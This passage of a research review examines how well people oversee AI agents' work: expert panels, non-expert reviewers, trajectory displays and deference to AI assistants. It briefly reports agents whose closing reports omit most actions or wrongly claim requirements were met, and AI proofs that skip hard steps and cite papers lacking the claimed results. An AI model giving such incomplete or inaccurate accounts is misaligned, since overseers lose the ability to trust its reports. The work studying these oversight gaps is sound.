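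Many of the errors that agents make are hard to plant. In *OSReward*, annotators tagged 86% of failed runs with reasoning or planning errors, such as breaking the task down wrongly or misunderstanding the software. Deleting a line doesn't imitate these errors well. A study could instead plant errors copied from real failures.

### Tasks with no single right verdict

When a task leaves something unspecified, experts can disagree, as the participants in the aquarium task did. For example, ninety days without a purchase may mean that a supermarket has lost a customer, but it means little for a furniture shop, so two data scientists who make different assumptions about the business could reach opposite verdicts on the same analysis.

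A verdict can depend on how a number is rounded. Pisupati and colleagues describe a task that asked for average purchase amounts without saying how to round them. The agent gave correct averages to two decimal places, but the benchmark required many more and marked the answer wrong. *OSReward* counts even a correct answer as a failure if the agent guessed it or relied on memory. This rule is sensible for testing whether an agent did its job, but a manager who only wants the right answer could reasonably disagree with the verdict.

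Giving such rules to both raters and experts prevents some of these disputes, and screening the tasks prevents others. Sun and colleagues screened about 1,500 proposed instructions, partly to remove ambiguous ones, and kept about 800.

A study can also keep the experts' disagreement and measure it. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches but rated these patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable. They apparently disagreed with earlier decisions mainly about finishing touches, which a plain accept or reject verdict would not have shown. If two of three data scientists accept an analysis, the team could record a verdict of two-thirds. No rater can agree with all three experts on that analysis, so the best possible agreement score is below 100%.

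### When the model is better than the experts

AI models now outperform specialists in parts of mathematics. A sandwiching study may still be possible there, because the experts only have to judge the work, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The study stops working once the experts can no longer tell good work from bad.

AI work can already be hard for experts to check. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written proofs of research problems that people had already solved. At least two specialists read each proof without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable proof. But the referees often found that a proof covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed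 result. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS, a university news site, that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

An earlier round had similar problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident in one of its model's proofs, which later turned out to be wrong. Experts also disagreed about whether one of Google DeepMind's proofs was valid, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

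Once a model judges work better than the panel does, the scores become misleading. Suppose the panel is right about 94 of 100 runs and an AI judge is right about all of them. Measured against the panel, the AI judge scores 94%, and a manager who follows it appears to make six mistakes. Training managers to repeat the panel's errors would raise their scores. Expert accuracy would also no longer be the upper limit, so the gap recovered would not show how much improvement was still possible.

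A proof checker, such as Lean, can replace part of the expert panel. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so it rejects a proof that skips its hardest step, however convincing the proof looks. The proof must be written in a formal language, but AI models can now do much of the translation.

However, the checker cannot confirm that the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. If a definition is slightly wrong, the program may accept a valid proof of a different and much easier theorem. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions. The referees of Abouzaid and colleagues also assessed whether a proof was original and gave proper credit. Several solutions to one problem reused wording and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor without citing it. A proof checker would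 not detect this.

Most agent work can't be fully specified in formal terms. For the customer analysis, the team could test the predictions without relying on any expert's opinion by waiting three months to see which customers left. But if the manager calls the listed customers and persuades them to stay, correct predictions will look wrong, so the shop would have to leave a random group uncalled.

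Even then, the outcome might not reveal that the label is circular. Customers who have bought nothing for ninety days may well be more likely to leave, so a worthless model could produce a fairly good list. The team would have to compare that list with one of the longest-inactive customers. A good result would still not show that the agent's reasoning was sound, and a delayed verdict comes too late to prevent a costly decision.

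Planted errors remain useful when experts can no longer judge the work reliably. Researchers can take a proof that proof-checking software has accepted, insert an invalid step into its ordinary written version, and know that the step is wrong even if no referee would find it. This tests whether people can catch errors that experts would miss, but only errors that the researchers, or a model they use, could construct.

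## How well do non-experts judge agent work unaided?

Non-experts who review AI work without help find some flaws but miss many others, including some they know enough to recognise. The closest evidence comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), which asked marketing and sales professionals to review data analyses that an AI model had written and run.

### What business users noticed

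The model, Llama 3.1, worked on eight tasks using 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. It wrote code, revised it until it ran without errors, and then described its methods and results in plain language. The reviewers saw only this description, after Virk and Liu had corrected anything in it that didn't match the code. Virk and Liu also excluded coding errors, because nobody could have found those in the text. The remaining flaws were poor choices of method or presentation, and every analysis had at least one.

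Virk and Liu sorted the flaws by the kind of knowledge that would reveal them. The table gives five examples.

| Question put to the AI | Flaw in the analysis | Knowledge that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model best predicts sales? | The only measure of accuracy was hard to interpret | Technical, or just careful thought |
| Which changes would maximise sales? | It treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could change | Marketing |
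| How much would sales rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tried only $1,000 | Technical, or just careful thought |
| What drives sales growth that lasts several weeks? | It did not look for delayed effects | Technical |
| Why do sales suddenly peak on certain dates? | It ignored holidays | Marketing |

Ten people took the first survey. All had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They had good reason to look hard for mistakes. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. They also had to restate the AI's method in their own words.

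Between them they named 79 flaws. About 72% involved technical content, 33% involved marketing, and 41% required neither kind of knowledge; some flaws fell into more than one category. (These percentages fit a total of 54 better than 79, perhaps because several people named the same flaw.) So people without technical training could make valid technical criticisms, but not reliably. Many of the flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten people missed some that could have led directly to a bad decision. Some criticisms were also wrong. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

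Nobody named a variable that the AI should have added when its task was to find new variables for predicting sales, and nobody objected when it looked for the best marketing plan only among levels of spending the company had already tried. Spending more on advertising than before is an obvious idea in marketing, so a manager would want to know that the analysis had excluded it, even though a data scientist might defend that limit because a model's predictions are less reliable outside the range of its data.

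The reviewers listed shortcomings and did not accept or reject the work. The set contained no flawless analyses, so the survey cannot show how often they would have rejected good work. Virk and Liu also drew up the reference list of flaws themselves, adding those that participants found, and had no data scientists review the same analyses. The survey meets the condition that reviewers be human non-experts, but it doesn't measure how far they fall short of experts.

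### Numbered steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in running text and that reviewers struggled to imagine what else the AI could have done. They tested both ideas with 18 new participants. Each person reviewed four analyses written as numbered steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

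The numbered steps seemed to help with one flaw, the analysis that tried only one price. Eight of nine people who saw the steps alone noticed it, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives and five of ten in the original survey. Even this result is uncertain, because a gap at least as large as eight against four would occur about 13% of the time if the two new formats were equally good.

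People who saw the alternatives found fewer flaws on three tasks, where the alternatives were technical and the actual flaws were simpler. On four other tasks they found by far the most flaws, but not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general. Some people recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others did not, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

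The written descriptions may also have made the work harder for reviewers to judge. One chief marketing officer complained that without data or illustrations, "we're just supposed to trust the results". *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 22 analysts could consult explanations, code, charts and data tables. Those comfortable with code read it, while others preferred the explanations or went back to the original data when they could not tell where an intermediate result came from. Unlike the marketing manager with a spreadsheet, Virk and Liu's participants could not go back to the original data.

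In other ways their task was easier than judging a real trajectory, because the descriptions were short and accurate. Llama 3.1 is also an old model. Current agents make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Programmers judging correct and incorrect assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could tell good assertions from bad ones. Unlike non-experts, the participants knew how to program, and they judged single lines of code instead of trajectories. The experiment is still useful here because it shows how well people judge work they can read.

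An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition when the program runs and reports an error if the condition is false. For example, an assertion can check that a list is in order after a function is supposed to have sorted it. Some researchers hope that people will be able to oversee AI-written code by reviewing assertions instead of the whole program, which only works if people can tell when an assertion is wrong.

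Each participant saw ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. In the most extreme case, the function returned the items that two lists had in common, each once. The faulty assertion kept duplicates from one of the lists, so it would sometimes report an error when the function's answer was right. Only 10% of the people who saw it recognised the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

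At these rates, programmers would be right about 61% of the time if half of the assertions were correct, above the deference baseline of 50%. If nine in ten were correct, they would be right about 71% of the time, well below the baseline of 90%. Their confidence didn't indicate whether they were right, averaging around 4 out of 5 either way. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 123 seconds on incorrect assertions that they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

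Some assertions came with an AI-written explanation, which the researchers varied to match the assertion exactly, be stricter than it, be looser than it, or be stricter in some ways and looser in others. Explanations did not improve people's judgments overall, even when they were accurate. Accuracy was 54% with the looser explanations, which left out part of what the assertion required, and 63% with no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but people did significantly worse with looser explanations than with exact ones. They were also more confident with looser explanations than with none. A vague summary can apparently make code feel easier to understand without helping people judge it.

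More experienced programmers were no more accurate in the assertion study. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where beginners fixed 17% of the defects that the supplied tests did not catch, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The two results may be compatible. Everyone in the assertion study could already read Python, and few programmers write assertions often, so years of general experience may have given them little practice at this kind of logic. The other study also had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so its percentages are rough.

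The assertions came from older GPT models. A newer model would write fewer faulty ones, but that wouldn't make the faulty ones easier to recognise.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People can also oversee an agent while it works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. For example, a shop might tick a consent box in advance or make registration look compulsory when it is optional. The agent was Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf.

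Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks by themselves and oversaw Operator on eight others. Each of the 16 mock websites contained one manipulative design, and the researchers did not tell participants what the study was about. In the oversight condition, people watched a recording of Operator. They could pause it, let it continue if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The researchers recorded whether each person avoided the manipulation, asked whether they had noticed it, and interviewed them.

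Across the 16 designs, people avoided an average of 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures the avoidance rate rose in ten, stayed the same in four where everyone had already avoided the manipulation, and fell in two.

Much of the improvement may be due to Operator. When the researchers tested it by itself earlier, it avoided 11 of the designs and paused to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, someone who approved everything would have avoided those 11. The five designs on which Operator paused are a better test of human judgment.

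| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

On these five, the average rose from 33% to 54%. But many people avoided a manipulation without identifying it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of their answers when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent chose and ignored the rest of the page. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, a problem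 that the displays tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* were meant to reduce.

If a study scored only outcomes, these lucky stops would count as good oversight. They would be less common in practice, because participants lost nothing by skipping a recording, while a real user who stops the agent still has to buy the product. Each percentage also comes from only about 11 people. Unlike the marketing manager, these participants could have done the tasks themselves, so their errors came mostly from limited attention and from what the screen showed them.

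### Four reasons for missing an error

Sometimes the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge. In the attrition study by Ma and colleagues, none of the 11 people whose notebooks relied on a circular label noticed the problem. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided it were data scientists. Expertise can help, but four of the 11 who missed the problem counted as experts, based on their own ratings of their data-science experience.

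In other cases the reviewer has the knowledge but doesn't apply it. Marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales, yet most of Virk and Liu's participants did not object when the AI ignored holidays. Virk and Liu attribute this to the difficulty of using familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. More marketing expertise would therefore do little to help, but some training in data analysis might make it easier for people to think about their own business. A simpler remedy might be to ask reviewers which dates matter before showing them the analysis. There is little evidence yet for either idea.

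Omissions are a separate problem because nothing on the page looks wrong. Ma and colleagues also asked their 20 participants, without AI help, to improve a plan for a data analysis and criticise a finished notebook. Fourteen objected to a step, stated in the text, that removed everyone who had not used the product. In the notebook, product use had almost no relationship with time spent in meetings or on email, with correlations of about −0.005. The written interpretation explained what a high or negative correlation would mean but did not state that there was no relationship. None of the participants, including the eight experts, noticed this omission.

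The format of the work may matter too. Twelve people objected to the removal of users in the plan, but only five in the notebook. Some may not have wanted to repeat themselves, though a bad decision may also be easier to spot in a short plan than in a finished analysis full of code and charts.

Experts can miss omissions even in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They flagged 51% of the assessments that wrongly reported something, 40% of those that wrongly left something out, and 10% of the correct ones.

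A list of what the work should contain would make omissions easier to find. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud, and some noticed a missing condition by comparing the assertion with the function's description point by point. The marketing manager could use such a list without being able to write one, but in a sandwiching study the experts can't provide it.

Finally, people may trust a result because the method sounds reasonable. One marketing associate approved of an analysis that compared two prediction models, calling the comparison a "productive idea". The better model had a mean squared error of about 134 million, and the square root of that is a typical error of roughly 11,600 in the units used for sales. Whether that is good depends on how much the company normally sells. The description did not include that comparison, so there was no clear evidence that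 the model was any good. This kind of trust can overlap with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but a plausible method could be just as persuasive coming from a person.

Programmers made a similar mistake when they relied on checks that could not have revealed the defect. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to subtract refunds from members' bills, but its code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In the 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects, people relied only on the required tests in six and made only general checks in another 23. In 35 attempts they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

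Expertise helps with this kind of misplaced trust if the expert knows how a method can fail and how to test for it. Simply recognising a method as standard could make an expert more trusting. The programmers who thought aloud made 50 judgments. Seven of the 12 that involved intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

A list of missed flaws doesn't show which of these causes was responsible. A manager who accepts an analysis that ignores holidays may not have realised the method left them out, may not have thought about them, or may have assumed the model dealt with them. A study could find out by asking the manager, after the verdict, whether the analysis took holidays into account and whether that matters. A manager who then sees the flaw already knew enough to catch it, while one who still doesn't see it probably needs the method explained.

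## Does a clearer display of the trajectory help?

Some errors are hard to find because they lie deep in a long record, so a clearer display of the trajectory might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The display the researchers developed seemed to make people faster and more confident, but it barely changed how often they were right.

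The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source system from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its designers wanted people to be able to step in during a run, for example to approve a booking (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). The ordinary display lists every step in text beside screenshots of the browser, with short summaries of groups of steps.

### The aquarium task

In the first study, people ran the agent on three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked, so the results reflect how well person and agent did together rather than how well people judged finished runs. One of the tasks was about annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium for a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would go four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at it ended in a wrong answer.

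The arithmetic is simple:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

The prices are the difficult part, and any error in the price of a day ticket is multiplied by four. If the agent guesses a child's ticket $5 too low, it understates the saving by $20. The agent often guessed that price, and only half of the people affected noticed.

It also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to get them. On a similar task about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed the opposite. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. So the agent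 seems to have taken whichever price was easiest to reach, regardless of where the family lived.

When scoring the task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. A stricter standard could only have lowered the success rate.

People did better at adding a pizza to an online order, where only one of nine completed attempts failed. In that attempt, the participant believed the log, which showed three items in the cart when there were two. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna appetisers from a recipe site failed, usually because the agent never scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen.

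Participants found the step list long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and checked the steps only if something seemed wrong. That is a reasonable way to save time, but when the answer is a plausible dollar amount for savings, they have no reason to look further. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the agent anyway.

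### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary of finished runs by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum membership, one assumption was that the family did not want to bring guests.

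Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three runs with each display. The full trajectory was always available too.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct outputs judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

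The specification looks best, but the researchers did not balance the tasks. Each display came with its own three questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. One of its wrong answers was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered a class before seven in the morning. Many people would doubt that however it was presented. One of the flowchart's wrong answers was a link to the wrong files for the dog genome, which is much harder to question. The scoring also differed, with "Insufficient information" counted as correct for both of the citation display's wrong answers but for only one of the two in each of the other displays. Even without these problems, a gap of six judgments in 23 could be due to chance.

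The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured just by seeing evidence for each part of the answer.

A flowchart of the agent's process can still reveal a missing step. For a question about hikes that people with children had recommended, a participant noticed that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. A flowchart is much less help when the agent took the right step but did it badly, because a box labeled "Read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read all of them or only two.

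The specification left out the process, which made it hard for people to place in context. They went back to the full trajectory eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. On average, people liked the full step list least of the four options, but the eight who ranked the options for checking an answer put it first.

### A checklist linked to the trajectory

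The new display in the third study was meant to combine the overview with the detail. It kept the full trajectory and added a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if nobody could tell, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on an entry took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the outputs were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but participants could keep working. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which makes the comparison fairer. The counts in the table follow from the averages they report.

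| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a correct output (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy was two verdicts out of 48, both on correct outputs that people no longer rejected. The false acceptance rate was 46% with either display, so the new one did not make people less likely to approve bad work.

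The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary display, people who accepted an output were noticeably less confident when it was wrong. With the new display, they were about equally confident whether the output they accepted was right or wrong, so low confidence no longer helped identify the wrong ones.

With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured them with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread:

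g = small-sample correction × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

For confidence in wrong outputs, the difference is 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.34. This gives an effect size of 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of the new display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
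| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong output | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the display may have affected accuracy, but too little for a study of twelve people to detect. The time saving could also be chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if 22 judgments from at most twelve people were independent. Different people may also have accepted wrong outputs with each display.

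*HANSEL* also found a rise in confidence, which makes the result more believable. Its display showed the few web pages an agent had relied on, with its search filters still in place and the relevant passages highlighted. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. People who answered correctly took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 with an ordinary display.

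Participants saved time partly by doing less independent checking. In half of the cases where they reached the right answer with the new display, they never left the display, compared with 2 of 42 cases with the ordinary one. Some participants used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own search. Others only confirmed that the agent had done what they expected before accepting the answer.

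### Too much detail or too little

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explain these results as a conflict between detail and readability. A full list of steps contains the details that would expose an error, but so many that people stop reading carefully. A summary is easy to read, but it leaves out how well the agent carried out each step, and people find a list of sensible steps reassuring.

A display can safely omit most of a trajectory. *HANSEL* labelled 96 web-agent runs by hand and found that only about three steps in twelve mattered for checking the answer. The rest were page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches. It is difficult to choose which steps to keep, particularly if the agent makes the choice.

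Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's closing report mentioned about one action in eleven. This figure exaggerates how much is missing, because they matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the five settings files" would count as mentioning only one of the five updates. Reports were also no fuller in sessions where a person later had to correct the work, so a reader can't count on the agent to give more detail when something has gone wrong.

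The checklist in the third study had a related weakness. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The tick made the agent's mistake look more official, and one participant complained that it made the system seem "100% confident".

This was a fair way to imitate a product that builds its checklist from the agent's record. An automatic version might add its own mistakes, though a separate checker might also catch some of the agent's. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. They could test this by showing the same requirements without ticks and letting people decide whether the agent had met them.

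Even accurate annotations would cover only what the agent found. One question in the third study was which members of Apple's board had not been senior executives at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. A rater could check every screenshot about that person, find them all accurate, and still miss the other two. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

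### Displays that did improve accuracy

Other experiments have found much larger benefits, but they gave people an easier task. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) drew a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and asked 20 people with experience of such agents ten multiple-choice questions about what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. With the diagram, they answered 95% correctly, compared with 76% with ordinary logs, and took less than half the time. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) had eight people look up facts about an agent's run, such as how long it had spent on something. Their accuracy was 93% with the paper's display and 80% with an older one.

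In both studies, people knew from the question what to look for, but a manager deciding whether to accept an analysis doesn't know whether it contains an error. These displays would help once the manager suspected a specific error.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, came closer to testing that decision. They asked 125 students whether an AI model's solutions to school maths problems were correct. Students who saw the solution as an interactive graph were right 86% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw plain text. They also identified the faulty step more often (85% compared with 66%). However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The solutions were also short and the students could do the problems themselves, so a clear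 layout of the steps was most of the help they needed.

### What this means for non-experts

The Magentic-UI studies used real trajectories and checked people's verdicts against known answers, but they were not full sandwiching studies, because the participants were familiar with agents and could often do the tasks themselves. In the second study, participants estimated that a typical task would take them seven or eight minutes by hand, roughly as long as they spent reviewing the agent's answer and talking through their thoughts.

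The marketing manager cannot redo the tasks. If redoing them did even out the results for the two displays, as the researchers suspect, a display could matter more to the manager, but it could help or hurt.

A list of assumptions might well help. If it showed that the agent had counted everyone inactive for ninety days as lost, the manager could object that the shop's customers buy only twice a year, which the agent may not know. But that entry would not reveal the circular label, and a green tick beside "model is accurate" would give the manager a reason to stop checking.

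Some evidence about people who cannot check the work comes from a study of single answers rather than agent trajectories. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to very hard entrance-exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the correct ones and still 54% of the wrong ones.

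This is the same pattern as in the third Magentic-UI study, where the extra information led people to accept more good work without rejecting more bad work. It did make them more accurate overall (60% compared with 54%), so Palod and colleagues are a little harsh in calling such explanations persuasive but not informative. The comparison is rough because each group had only 25 people.

People were poor judges of whether the reasoning had helped them. When they rated it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they didn't rate it helpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion. Developers therefore shouldn't choose a display because users say it helps them find errors. Participants in *HANSEL* rated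 the new display much higher for this, but they were only slightly better at correcting wrong answers.

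## Do assisted raters check the work or defer to the AI?

A display leaves the judging to the rater, but an AI assistant can tell the marketing manager that the analysis is sound or that its accuracy figure is meaningless. If the manager's verdicts then improve, the manager may have used the assistant to check the work or may have just repeated its opinion. A manager who only repeats the assistant's opinion adds no oversight and will approve every flawed analysis that the assistant approves.

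The experiments on this question used single answers rather than agent trajectories, and in some of them people could have solved the problems alone. They are evidence about how people treat AI advice, but they are not full sandwiching results.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU is mostly practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many needing specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension, here on 5,000-word stories with a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and then a different 100 without it. The table leaves out the two people who did unusually well unaided.

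| Share of answers correct | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the reading task. The 55% is rough because the expert score on the exam questions is only a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

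Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could discover which ways of questioning the model worked. This feedback would not be available if nobody knew the answer. Participants seem to have learned little from it, because their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

Many participants checked the model's answers by questioning it further. On exam questions, they asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Finding the quotation confirms that the model did not invent it, but consistent answers to an exam question may still be wrong.

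People still accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, the answer was correct only 81% of the time.

### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

People can beat both the model and their own unaided score without judging any of the model's arguments, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the others. *Confirmation bias* says this strategy probably explains part of the gain on the exam questions.

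A rough calculation gives the score this rule could produce. People who knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 57%, as the participants did without help. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they find hard. For the timed reading, the same calculation gives 72%. People scored about five points higher than that, perhaps because they could check quotations.

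The benefit of the rule over using the model alone is:

gain = share of questions the person knows × model's error rate on those questions

With both figures at 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points. If a better model made mistakes on only 5% of the questions people know the answers to, the gain would be about two points. The marketing manager might still catch a mistake about the customers, but the rule would never expose a circular label, because the manager doesn't know enough to object.

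The evidence that participants used this rule comes from their conversations. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reading questions showed no such difference.

This pattern fits the rule but doesn't establish it. Hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the conversations helped. People also sent several messages before most correct answers, more than they needed to copy an answer.

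### Questioning a model that is usually right

The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* used questions that people could seldom answer from their own knowledge. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first stated how likely they thought each answer was, then questioned GPT-3.5 and stated their probabilities again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the instructions recommended methods that had seemed to work for earlier participants.

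When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly (75%). People were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by copying its direct answers.

Half of the participants also read the model's argument for each of the two answers before questioning the model, a one-round form of debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not read the arguments. The model's own accuracy was 75%, and only the group without the arguments was clearly below that. The arguments helped when the model's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

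Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. The overall score implies that people were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right.

Even the 38% overstates how often people caught a mistake. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so someone who simply believed it would also have been right. In 40 cases, or about a fifth of the model's mistakes, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that is wrong but consistent.

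A bonus made no detectable difference, though the incentive was weak. The researchers told half of the participants about a £6 bonus, which they would earn if an AI model could improve its accuracy by at least ten percentage points by imitating how they asked questions. The bonus did not depend directly on the participants' own answers, and nobody earned it.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

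The second experiment gave its 106 participants, who were freelancers in the UK, more time and better pay. They worked on questions from similar fields over several weeks. They stated their probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after 20 minutes of online research. Half of them received guidance in the form of six questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written.

Participants' research left both groups no more accurate than the model and made them more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so they did notice some signs of trouble, but usually not enough to change their minds. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

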